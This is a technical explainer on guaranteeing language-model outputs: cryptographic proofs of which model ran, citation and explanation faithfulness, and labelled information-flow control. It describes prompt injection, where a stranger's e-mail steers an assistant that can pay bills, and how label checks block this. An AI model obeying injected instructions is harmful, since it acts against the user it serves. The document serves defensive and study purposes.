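# Provable guarantees for language-model outputs: faithful process and correct content

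## What can be guaranteed about an answer

Language models produce text by predicting how a given text continues, and their mistakes read as fluently as their correct answers. People who rely on them for questions about leases, case law, medication or mathematics therefore want some assurance beyond the wording. A *process guarantee* is an assurance that a stated procedure ran as specified, whether or not its result is true. Examples are assurances that a particular model ran or that software copied a quotation character for character. A *content guarantee* is an assurance that what the output states is true, or true at a stated rate, relative to a stated standard. The standard may be a set of formal rules, a reference document or a sample of answers that people have marked right or wrong, and any of these can contain mistakes.

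Engineers can often mathematically prove guarantees about how an answer was produced. Guarantees that its content is correct are harder to obtain, and they are only as reliable as the standard used to judge correctness.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the process repeats on the longer text. Because of the draw, the same question can produce different answers. If the possible outputs have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent draws differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ². *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), a single-author company preprint, gives a figure of 87.5% for probabilities about as spread out as an even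 choice among eight tokens. An operator can remove the draw by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. The output is then mostly repeatable, though hardware can round differently from run to run. Repeatability doesn't make the output more likely to be true, because no step in the process compares the text with the facts.

Retrieval-augmented generation ranks passages by their similarity to a question and adds the top few to the model's prompt. The search measures similarity either by counting shared words or by turning the question and passages into vectors and comparing their directions. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, for example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) cut a document collection into passages of about 100 tokens, retrieved five per question and numbered them. In the prompt, they told the model to answer only from those passages, to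 end each sentence with one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages fell short. These instructions are only text in the input, and the model can still answer from information it learned in training while citing a passage.

### The lease example

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she must give to end her lease. Clause 12 requires 60 days, but an addendum that she and the landlord signed later changes this to 30. The assistant answers "60 days, clause 12". One can ask at least five separate questions about this answer.

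1. Did the declared model run? The provider may have advertised a large model and served a cheaper one.
2. Did the assistant copy the quotation exactly? If it displays the wording of clause 12, every character should match the file.
3. Does the clause support the claim? It does. Clause 12, read alone, entails 60 days.
4. Did the clause cause the answer? The model might have produced "60 days" for any lease of this type and attached clause 12 because the number appears there.
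5. Is the answer true? It is false, and a tenant who relies on it may pay an extra month's rent.

The answer can be yes to every question except the last. The reverse also happens when a cheap substitute model guesses "30 days", cites nothing and is right. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) also separates answers from citations, and notes that a false answer can carry a correct citation when the document itself is wrong.

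A guarantee about process can cover which model ran, how the quotation reached the screen and what caused the answer. A guarantee about content can cover whether the answer is supported or whether it is true, which differ here in the standard used to check it. The answer "60 days" is correct according to clause 12 but wrong under the lease as amended. A system could therefore guarantee that its answer is correct under the original lease, and the tenant could still lose money by relying on it.

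### The parts of a guarantee

A *specification* is an exact statement of the property that a guarantee covers. "The displayed text is identical to the text of clause 12 in this file" is a specification that a short program can test, whereas "The answer is reliable" is too vague to test. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers running reinforcement learning for such models, gives three conditions for trusting an automatic check: the check must execute correctly, its acceptance conditions must represent the task, and the model under test must be unable to tamper with it. A check that executes correctly can still accept a bad output if its acceptance conditions omit a requirement. For example, if the specification for the tenant's assistant doesn't mention addenda, the check can accept an answer that ignores them.

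The *trusted base* is everything that must work or be true for the guarantee to hold. Changing the method usually moves the trust elsewhere without removing it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proving which computation a commercial model provider ran, describes the alternatives by what the user must trust. If a special chip is used to certify the computation, the user must trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as timing. If the provider signs a receipt, the user must trust the provider, the party under suspicion. The trusted base includes people too. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), a program checker tests code against a formal contract, and the correctness claims depend on both the checker working and a human reviewer having got the contract right.

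Koomullil sorts such assumptions into four tiers: the basic axioms of the proof checker, standard theorems that nobody has yet formalised as required, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by a learned model or a human expert. According to Koomullil, further work on formal libraries could eliminate the need to assume the theorems and the cryptographic assumptions. The judgements would remain, because if a model trained to recognise entailment classifies clause 12 as supporting "60 days", mathematics cannot prove that the classification is correct.

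A *certificate* is evidence, separate from the answer, that another program can check. It is useful because the checker can be small and does not have to rely on whatever produced the answer. But the check must also cover the certificate's assumptions. In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, a placeholder named "sorry" can stand in for any missing proof, so Koomullil counts a certificate as valid only if it passes Lean's checker and an audit finds no undeclared assumptions.

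*Soundness* is the property that a checker accepts no false statement of the kind it checks, or accepts one only with negligible probability. Freivalds' check of a matrix product can achieve this with little computation. Suppose a server returns C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes on the order of n³ multiplications. The checker instead picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes A(Br) and Cr with on the order of n² multiplications, and compares them. The two results always agree if C is right, and disagree with probability at least one half if C is wrong in even one entry, provided the server fixed C without access to r. After twenty independent rounds, the checker accepts a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

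*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses checks of this kind in a setting where a person questions a model about a claim. It bounds the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the model follows, given limits on how often each check can pass a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. The companion property, completeness, is that an honest prover with a true claim should get it accepted. The two properties conflict when the checker is fallible, because each additional check guards against false claims but also gives true ones another chance to fail.

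The phrase "of the kind it checks" matters because a proof of inference shows that a given model, on a given input, produces a given output. The proof can be sound even when that output is "60 days".

### Verifying a computation and verifying a claim about the world

Koomullil distinguishes two kinds of verification. Semantic verification would establish that an output is correct about the world, for example that a diagnosis is right or a legal brief is sound. This would require a formal description of the relevant part of the world, and Koomullil sets it aside. Computational verification takes the inputs as given and establishes only that the output meets a written specification. For example, it can establish that the retrieved documents support exactly 82.3% of an answer's claims by weight, with the support scores taken as inputs.

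*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) draws a similar distinction, noting that a model can run exactly as declared, compute a confident falsehood, and pass a cryptographic check of the computation. But Basu's "semantic integrity" is more modest than Koomullil's semantic verification. It requires only that the evidence support the claims, for example that an assistant that reports three emails actually got three from the mail tool. Under Koomullil's definitions, much of this check is computational because it compares the output with a recorded input. If the mail tool missed a message, the output would still match the record, but the number given to the user would be wrong.

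The authenticity of a model's inputs needs a separate guarantee, because a model can run correctly on a doctored lease. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable records of conversations with models, treats input authenticity and correct execution as independent concerns.

These two senses do not correspond exactly to process and content. A content guarantee can be computational if someone has written the standard down. For example, a program can verify that "60 days" follows from a formal rule that encodes clause 12. People must still determine whether that rule matches the tenant's actual obligation.

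### Verdicts and warrants

Automated fact-checking has the same problem. In *SoK*, a review of 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) criticize the typical system for returning little more than a label of true or false. A reader cannot tell which document determined the label, what would have changed it, or whether the same claim, reworded, would have received the same label. They call what is missing a *warrant*, an artefact separate from the verdict that can be checked on its own and states what was guaranteed and on what grounds.

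In the lease example, the verdict is "60 days". A useful warrant would identify the file, cite clause 12, and list the documents searched. A reader who saw no addendum on the list would know to look for one. The answer would still be false, but the error would be much easier to find.

A warrant can be valid but useless. Kekatos and colleagues give a characteristic failure for each type. A formal proof may prove a mistranslated claim, and a monitor on a running system may miss the one event that mattered because nobody recorded it. Their worked example is the claim that unemployment in Cyprus fell by 10% in 2025. Existing tools can check the arithmetic once somebody has fixed the population, the dates, the measure and the version of the data, but they found no formally specified method for fixing these. They also found no benchmark that scores whether a verdict follows from its evidence. A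 system that supplies a proof therefore scores the same as one that supplies a matching label, so developers have little reason to build systems that supply proofs. Their search followed citations outward from a starting set, so it may have missed some works.

### Why fact-checkers regulate procedure

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), at the Poynter Institute for journalism, has a written standard for human fact-checkers. It accepts organisations as signatories after independent assessors compare them with 31 criteria. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* groups the criteria under five commitments: non-partisanship and fairness, transparency of sources, transparency of funding and organisation, transparency of methodology, and honest corrections. Kekatos and colleagues observe that four of the five constrain the process of checking rather than its output, and that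 a code of this sort has the structure of a specification. The remaining commitment, on funding and organisation, concerns who the checkers are, so none of the five guarantees that a verdict is true.

The choice makes sense given what an assessor can see. To certify verdicts, the network would have to redo the checks, and its own verdicts would then need certifying. The checkers have no direct access to the facts either. The ethnographer Lucas Graves, whose study Kekatos and colleagues draw on, found that they reconcile a claim with a web of accepted sources. An outside assessor can see whether a fact-check names its sources, consults more than one and links to a corrections policy. The organisation also controls these things, whereas new evidence can overturn a careful verdict. And the code sets the same process whoever made the claim, which gives some protection against bias even where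 nobody agrees on the right answer. *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles*, an account of the code by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, adds that the principles are deliberately broad because members work under very different political conditions.

Following a procedure does not guarantee a correct answer. In the lease example, a checker who cites clause 12, links to it and explains the method has been transparent but still gets the answer wrong. The code's main defence is to require signatories to give sources in enough detail for readers to replicate the work, and to correct mistakes openly. Kekatos and colleagues call the sources requirement auditability and distinguish it from soundness, because being able to retrace the steps does not establish that the conclusion follows from the evidence. After an error like the one in the lease, an institution can change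 the procedure, for example by requiring checkers to search for later amendments to any contract.

### Four uses of the word "faithful"

Much of the literature on these guarantees uses the word "faithful", with at least four meanings.

*Faithful execution* means that the output is what the declared model computes on the given input. According to *NanoZK* (2026), which presents a system for proving inference, a provider can violate this by secretly substituting a cheaper model or a stored answer, or by returning text that did not come from the advertised computation.

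*Faithful citation* has a loose and a strict sense. Many authors call an answer faithful if the source supports it. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on summaries, calls a sentence faithful only if the source document directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Wallat and colleagues call such support correctness, but they call a citation faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it.

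The causal condition matters in practice. Khan and Bhuyan had a model answer questions with citations, copied four words of an answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three question sets drawn from Wikipedia, and for about 3% on a set drawn from the web. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so these rates may not carry over to larger systems. Even when a citation does not change under this test, the cited passage may have had no influence on the answer.

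A *faithful explanation* is a model's account of its reasoning that reflects what actually produced the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the account sounds. For example, if an assistant tells a tenant "I found no later amendment", the tenant will probably be reassured whether or not the assistant searched for one. Researchers cannot observe the reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies, which can disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

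*Faithful formalisation* means translating a sentence into a formal language while preserving its meaning (Feng, Mao and colleagues, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, 2026). A formal statement can follow every rule of its language, and even have a proof, but still mean something different from the original sentence. A faithful translation of a false statement must therefore also be false, so a translator that silently corrects mistakes is unfaithful (*FaithformBench*, 2026). If such a translator had turned the assistant's "60 days" into a formula with 30 in it, a checker would have approved the formula, but the tenant would still have read "60 days".

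## Cryptographic proof of which model ran

Cryptography can answer the first question about the lease example, whether the declared model ran. Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a smaller model costs less to run. The tenant can't tell from the words "60 days, clause 12" whether the provider has substituted one. A proof of inference is a certificate that lets the tenant check which model ran without seeing its weights, the numbers set by training, which many companies keep secret.

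### From commitment to check

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual procedure, which has six steps.

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture: the number of layers, their widths and the operations in each.
2. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. One way to make a commitment is to hash the weights in blocks, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one short value remains. Changing any weight changes this value, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two sets of weights that share it.
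3. The user sends a prompt.
4. The provider runs the model and returns the output.
5. The provider constructs a proof that the run satisfied all the equations that define the model's computation.
6. The user gives the architecture, commitment, prompt, output and proof to a checking program, which accepts or rejects.

Opening a commitment means producing the data that match it. If a sound checker accepts a proof for architecture A, commitment C, prompt x and output y, then some weights W open C, and A with weights W produces y from x.

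The proof is *zero-knowledge* if it reveals nothing about W beyond what can be learned from the public values. Cryptographers show this with a simulator, a program that never sees the weights but generates proofs that nobody can tell apart from real ones. The simulator doesn't help anyone cheat, because it may choose the checker's random challenges and a real provider can't.

The statement contains a commitment but no product name, so someone has to establish which commitment belongs to which model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system in which a registry publishes the commitment along with the model. Anyone can recompute the commitment if the weights are public, but if they are private, users have to trust whoever vouches for it.

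### Turning a model into equations

The equations use whole numbers modulo a prime p, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of p. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each operation. A GPU can change the order of additions depending on how many requests it processes together, which changes the rounding. This can change a token, which affects everything after it.

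A proof needs a single correct result for every step, so provers use fixed-point arithmetic. They store a number v as the integer nearest to 2ᶠ·v, with public rules for rounding. *NanoZK* uses f = 15 for normalised intermediate values, so 0.3 becomes 9,830 and neighbouring values are about 0.00003 apart. The provider must serve this integer version of the model to customers, because the proof doesn't cover the original.

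Solberg uses a prime p of about 2.1 billion, because numbers of that size are fast to process. If a sum could exceed p, a provider could replace a true value with a false one that differs by exactly p, and the equation would still hold modulo p. The system therefore also has to prove a bound on every quantity, to keep both sides of each equation below p.

Exponentials and other nonlinear functions don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. Provers put their values in a public table and prove that every input–output pair in the computation appears there. For the exponential, *NanoZK* uses a table of 1,024 points between −8 and 0 and draws straight lines between them. Solberg uses a test called LogUp. Suppose the computation uses values a₁ to a_N, and the provider states that table entry v occurs m(v) times. The checker tests the following equation at a random point Z:

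Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

A looked-up value that is missing from the table adds a term to the left side that no term on the right can match. But if the same false value a appears p times, its terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, and the test would miss it. A run of 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, which is less than p.

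Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *NanoZK* writes an equation for each individual multiplication. Most provers for large models instead use the *sumcheck protocol*, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources that proving requires. Like Freivalds' test, the protocol uses random challenges to catch errors.

Suppose the provider claims that a polynomial g sums to c over all 2ⁿ settings of n bits. The provider sends a one-variable polynomial g₁(X), which is the same sum with the first bit left as a variable. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = c, picks a random r₁, and asks the provider to justify the value g₁(r₁) in the same way. After n rounds, only the value g(r₁, …, rₙ) remains, and the checker can test it against the commitments.

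Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a false claim passes all n rounds with probability at most nd/|F|, where |F| is the number of possible challenges. Solberg uses a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements. A sum of a billion terms needs 30 rounds, so with degree 3 this probability is below 2⁻¹¹⁷. In practice, the provider derives each challenge by hashing its own earlier messages, so it can build the proof without a live exchange and anyone can check it later.

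### Seeds, prompts and retrieved documents

Sampling needs a random number for every token. If the provider chose these numbers, it could try many and keep the answer it liked best. Solberg has the client send a fresh random value, which the system hashes with the commitment, the prompt and the settings to produce a seed. The seed determines every random number, so the proof can cover the choice of each token. The provider can still refuse to answer until a client's value produces a seed it likes, and Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. The proof also covers the rule for when to stop. Otherwise, a provider could cut "60 days, unless an addendum changes this" to "60 days" and still pass the check. *NanoZK* covers only greedy decoding, which uses no random numbers.

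A proof covers the exact sequence of tokens that entered the model. Providers often put their own instructions before the user's text. Under Solberg's scheme, the check fails unless the client receives the whole sequence, including these instructions.

The same applies to retrieved documents. If the assistant places clause 12 in the prompt and the provider discloses the full prompt, the proof covers the clause as part of the input, but not the search that selected it or the authenticity of its text. *NanoZK* also has a mode in which an auditor receives only a commitment to the input. The auditor then learns that some fixed text led to the answer, but has to see the text to know whether it included the addendum.

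### Proving one layer at a time

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output and its own weights. *NanoZK* uses this structure to replace one very large proof with a separate proof for each layer.

The provider commits to the numbers that pass between layers. Let B₄ and B₅ be the commitments to the outputs of layers 4 and 5. The proof for layer 5 shows that the provider knows an input that opens B₄, an output that opens B₅ and weights that open the model commitment, and that these values satisfy the layer's equations. The proof for layer 6 uses B₅ as the commitment to its input, so the provider can't finish layer 5 with correct numbers and begin layer 6 with different ones. A chain of hashes fixes the order of the commitments, and further proofs connect the prompt to the first layer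 and the last layer to the answer.

For a model with L layers, the probability of accepting a false run is at most (L + 2) times the sum of the probabilities that a false layer proof passes, that someone finds a second way to open a commitment, and that two inputs produce the same hash. If each of these three probabilities is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound for a 12-layer model is about 10⁻³⁷.

The proofs are small. Each layer needs two proofs of about 3.5 kilobytes each, so a 12-layer model needs about 83 kilobytes in total. Their size barely grows as layers get wider.

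Proving time is a bigger problem. On a single CPU, the feed-forward part of a layer took about 6.3 seconds to prove after setup, whatever its width. The attention part, which combines information from different tokens, took 0.9 seconds at width 16 and 184 seconds at width 256. The largest complete layer measured in *NanoZK* had width 128 and took 94 seconds. *NanoZK* gives only projected times for GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with width 768: 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, and about 14 minutes for 12 layers in sequence or two minutes on 12 GPUs.

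These projections look optimistic. They assume that a GPU performs the most time-consuming operation 15 to 30 times faster than a CPU. In the paper's own test on a consumer GPU, the speed-up was at most about 8 times over a single CPU thread, and about 2 times over 32 threads. Checking a feed-forward proof takes 22 milliseconds, but the projected checking time for all of GPT-2 is about six minutes on one thread.

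*NanoZK* measures quality loss by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Its lookup tables changed perplexity by less than 0.01% in six tests. This is encouraging, but the models were small and the paper reports the tests inconsistently. The main text lists three models on two datasets, whereas the appendix lists six different tests, one of which used a single layer and has no perplexity figure.

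The proofs hide the weights and intermediate values from the person checking them. The provider still sees the prompt, as with any ordinary hosted model. The proofs also don't show how the model was trained or prevent someone from learning the weights by measuring the provider's hardware.

An auditor can save time by checking only some layers. This works only if the provider commits to the whole run before learning which layers the auditor will check, because otherwise it could cheat in the unchecked layers. If the auditor picks 3 of 12 layers at random, a provider that has altered one layer escapes with probability 3/4. If the provider alters one layer in each of ten runs and the auditor picks layers independently each time, the auditor catches it at least once with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, about 94%.

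### What the proofs cost

The table compares five systems. zkLLM brought proofs to models with 13 billion parameters in 2024, and zkGPT made proving faster for small models in 2025. FlashProve comes from Anthropic, and Solberg reports the figures used here. The systems ran on different hardware with different input lengths and security levels, and Xia and colleagues warn against comparing such figures directly.

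| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | under 200 KB | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 s for about 32 tokens | 101 KB | Xia and colleagues, *NanoZK* |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 | about 14 min (projected) | 83 KB | *NanoZK* |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | about 111 tokens per second | 18.8 MB | Solberg |
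| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |

Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, attempted a much larger model than zkLLM's. Wang converted DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, to integers and called the result ZK-DeepSeek. The conversion increased the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Wang describes ZK-DeepSeek as fully verifiable but timed only selected components, on an input of 24 tokens. Generating the proof for one matrix product took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days. An ordinary processor can compute the product itself, about 88 million multiplications, in well under a second. The proof was only about 35 kilobytes and took a third of a second to check. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but hadn't built one.

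In Solberg's figures from November 2026, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens without one, and a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. The baseline is Solberg's own engine for the integer model, which reads long prompts more slowly than a standard 8-bit engine, so the gap to a well-tuned commercial service is probably larger. Solberg calculates that the system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of this gain must come from newer hardware.

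The speed comes with other drawbacks. The proof is hundreds of times larger than zkLLM's, takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core, and isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof exposes a small part of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights. Its designers proved the soundness of the protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token of the reply, whereas Solberg's covers the whole reply.

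Solberg's integer model is also a little worse than the original. The two had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity was 8.3% higher than the original's, while a standard 8-bit version's was 0.7% higher. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A buyer who chose a model for its published scores should therefore ask for the scores of the version the proof covers.

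Proving takes so much computation partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas proof systems work with numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider also has to commit to the intermediate values of the computation. For a 32-billion-parameter model processing 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed values, nearly 20 per parameter.

### Cheaper checks and whom they require users to trust

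*Hardware attestation* relies on a chip that runs software in a protected area, designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key installed by the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published software. If the software also checks a hash of the weights, the user learns which model it loaded. This is much faster than a cryptographic proof, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to physical attacks. Wang notes that protected areas also have limited memory.

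Attestation can also support a promise that the provider does not keep prompts. The tenant's device encrypts her lease so that only the protected software can decrypt it, and anyone can inspect the published code to see whether it stores or forwards her text. A proof of inference can't support this promise, because it would still be valid if the provider kept a copy of the lease. But attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe, so somebody has to read the code and rule out every way that text could leave the protected area, including through error logs and other services that receive the prompt.

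In a *re-execution audit*, an auditor with a copy of the weights runs the same prompt with the same seed and compares the answers. This takes about as much computation as producing the original answer. The user has to trust the auditor, and the company must be willing to share its weights. Both machines also have to round numbers identically, or the auditor has to use a comparison that tolerates small differences, which gives only statistical assurance.

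If several providers run the same model, a referee can settle a disagreement without repeating all the work. Two providers compare their intermediate results and repeatedly halve the range containing their first difference, until only one step remains for the referee to recompute. Xia and colleagues point out that this method requires only one honest provider, but that an outsider can't verify the result alone.

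Auditors can also re-run a random sample of requests. If they check 1% of requests and a provider cheats on 300, they catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%. This strongly deters a company with many customers from cheating, but it gives the tenant little assurance about her own answer, which auditors probably never checked.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a faster cryptographic method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values but opens only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the check covers only the values on the path, it gives weaker assurance than a proof that covers every equation.

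### A valid proof of a false answer

Given only the tenant's question and clause 12, the committed model answers "60 days", and her checker accepts the proof. If an employee then noticed the addendum and changed the answer to "30 days", the checker would reject the correction, because the model didn't produce it. If the prompt included the addendum, the model could answer correctly, but if it still answered "60 days", that false answer would also have a valid proof.

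In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed that a valid proof also does not establish how much computation the provider spent on an answer.

The guarantee is most useful to people who already have reason to trust a particular model. If an independent laboratory has tested a model on tenancy questions, a proof can show a tenant that the same model answered her question. An auditor can use a commitment to connect test results to the model that customers use. A regulator could approve one version of a medical model and require the provider to show that it still runs that version.

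Auditors and regulators can also wait longer for a proof than someone in a conversation can. *NanoZK* is intended for medical, legal and regulatory decisions that can wait minutes, and for audits that can take hours or days. Gong and colleagues note that a provider can answer immediately and construct the proof only if an auditor later selects that request. But someone must keep the prompt and the answer until then, which makes it hard for the provider to promise to delete them unless users keep their own copies.

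## An assistant with proved limits on information flow

A proof of inference covers the whole prompt, no matter who wrote each part. This becomes a problem when an assistant can act as well as answer. Suppose the tenant's assistant can read her e-mail, see her bank balance and make payments. A stranger can e-mail her an instruction, and the model may follow it as though she had written it, which security researchers call *prompt injection*. The proof would still be valid because the declared model ran correctly.

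The weakness arises because a model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, reports that persistent attackers have consistently bypassed attempts to separate the two inside the prompt. It recommends treating the model as untrusted and having the surrounding software approve every action before it happens.

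Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, present a small programming language for building assistants this way. Every value in an LLMbda program has a label that records whether untrusted text or secret data could have influenced it, and the program can check this label before it acts. The researchers wrote the interpreter, the program that runs LLMbda code, in the proof-checking language Lean, and used Lean to check their proofs about it. Their main result is a form of *noninterference*, the property that changing inputs of one class can't change outputs of another.

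This is a process guarantee. It limits what could have affected a message or a payment, and it holds for any model, even one that an attacker controls.

### Labels and how they combine

Most of the paper's examples use two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A label is a set of these marks, so there are four labels: {} for trusted public data, {U}, {S} and {U, S}.

When a program combines two values, the result gets every mark that either of them had. The result's label is the *join* of the two labels, written ⊔, which here is the union of the two sets: {U} ⊔ {S} = {U, S}. If a program appends a sentence from a stranger's e-mail to the tenant's bank balance, the resulting text is both untrusted and secret. Information may flow from label l to label m, written l ⊑ m, only if m contains every mark in l. A program may therefore write public data to a secret file, but not secret data to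 a public one.

Labels can also list people. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If users A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text derived from both. If the same lists instead show who could have written to each document, the label for the combined text lists all four users, because any of them could have contributed.

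Information can also move without being copied. A program that prints "yes" if a balance is over £1,000 and "no" otherwise reveals something about the balance. LLMbda therefore keeps a label for the current point in the program, the *program-counter label*. Inside a branch that depends on a secret, this label contains S, and so does the label of every value the program computes there.

A program can also reveal a secret by not sending a message. If a program writes to a public conversation only when a secret condition holds, someone who sees no message learns that the condition is false. The interpreter prevents this by halting any run that tries to write to a public conversation from inside a branch that depends on a secret condition.

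### Separate conversations

Each conversation with the model has its own label. When a program sends the model a value, the interpreter adds the value to the conversation's history and joins the value's label to the history's label. LLMbda gives each reply the label of the whole history, without tracking which part affected the reply. After one untrusted e-mail enters the history, everything the model writes in that conversation is untrusted. If a reply is a program, the interpreter runs it under the same label.

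This rule is cautious, and it spreads marks quickly. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, calls the effect "taint explosion" and says it happens because any input token can influence any output token. The group is developing a way to measure how strongly a passage actually influenced an output, which could justify narrower labels.

LLMbda instead limits the spread with two commands, *fork* and *clear*. *Fork* runs some code in a copy of the conversation and restores the original afterwards. *Clear* empties the history and resets its label to the program-counter label. To quarantine an e-mail, a program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, give the model the e-mail with a question about it, and return the answer. The main conversation never contains the e-mail. The answer keeps its U mark, because leaving the quarantine doesn't make it trusted.

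According to Garby and colleagues, programmers using LLMbda can choose where to put the division between a planning model and a quarantined model, whereas earlier systems such as CaMeL build that division into their architecture.

### Following an address from an e-mail to an action

A tool can use the command *assert* to reject values with the wrong label. The command takes a label and a value, and halts the run unless the value's label flows to the given one. With the label {S}, for example, it accepts values labelled {} or {S} and halts on any value whose label contains U.

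Garby and colleagues use this command in a mail tool. A user asks the assistant to find an e-mail about a meeting and send its author a reminder. The run has five steps.

1. The model sees the user's request and writes a program. No untrusted text has entered the conversation, so the program's label is {}.
2. The program reads the latest e-mail, which has the label {U}.
3. A quarantined model extracts the sender's address from the e-mail. The address also has the label {U}.
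4. The program calls the mail tool with this address, and with a subject and body that the planning model wrote in step 1. The subject and body have the label {}.
5. The mail tool asserts that the subject and body contain no U mark, and puts the message in the queue.

The tool permits the untrusted address because its policy covers only the subject and body. The e-mail could not have changed the reminder's wording, but it did determine who receives it. To protect secrets, a programmer can add another policy, such as one that allows a message with a secret body to go only to recipients on an approved list.

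If the program inserted the same address into the body of a message, the body's label would become {U} and the tool's assertion would halt the run, blocking the message. A payment tool in the same paper also checks the recipient, so it would block a payment to an account number that came from an e-mail, even if the number was correct.

If an assistant reads the e-mail in its main conversation before writing the reminder, it can't use this mail tool. The reminder's subject and body would always be untrusted, so the tool would reject harmless reminders along with harmful ones.

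### The noninterference theorem

The theorem is about an observer who can see every value whose label flows to some label m. Two programs are indistinguishable to this observer, written e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, if they differ only inside values that the observer can't see. With m = {U}, the observer sees everything except secrets, so two programs that differ only in a secret balance, £200 in one and £9,000 in the other, are indistinguishable. With m = {S}, the observer sees only trusted values, so two programs that differ only in the text of an untrusted e-mail are indistinguishable.

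Because a model samples its replies, the same conversation can get different ones. The noninterference theorem therefore has to compare probabilities. If replies were deterministic, it could require that indistinguishable programs produce indistinguishable results.

Let μ(q) be the probability that the first program ends with a result that looks like q to the observer, and let ν(q) be the same probability for the second. Each set of probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν *compatible*, written μ ⌣ ν, if there is a third function ω that is at least as large as both for every q and still adds up to at most 1. They prove the following statement for every m:

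C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁ ⟹ ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

C₀ and C₁ are the starting conversations, e₀ and e₁ are the programs, and pc is the program-counter label. The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the results as the observer sees them. In words, hidden data can stop some runs from finishing, but it can't otherwise affect what the observer sees.

The proof constructs ω with a modified set of rules for running programs. Under these rules, a computation stops as soon as its label becomes hidden from the observer, and an empty value takes its place. The modified rules never use the hidden data, so they give the same ω for both programs. Programs also finish at least as often under the modified rules as under the real ones, because the modified rules skip work that might have run forever, so ω is at least as large as both μ and ν.

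### What "termination-insensitive" concedes

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee *termination-insensitive* because it lets hidden data affect whether a run finishes. If an assertion halts a run, that run also counts as unfinished because it has no final result.

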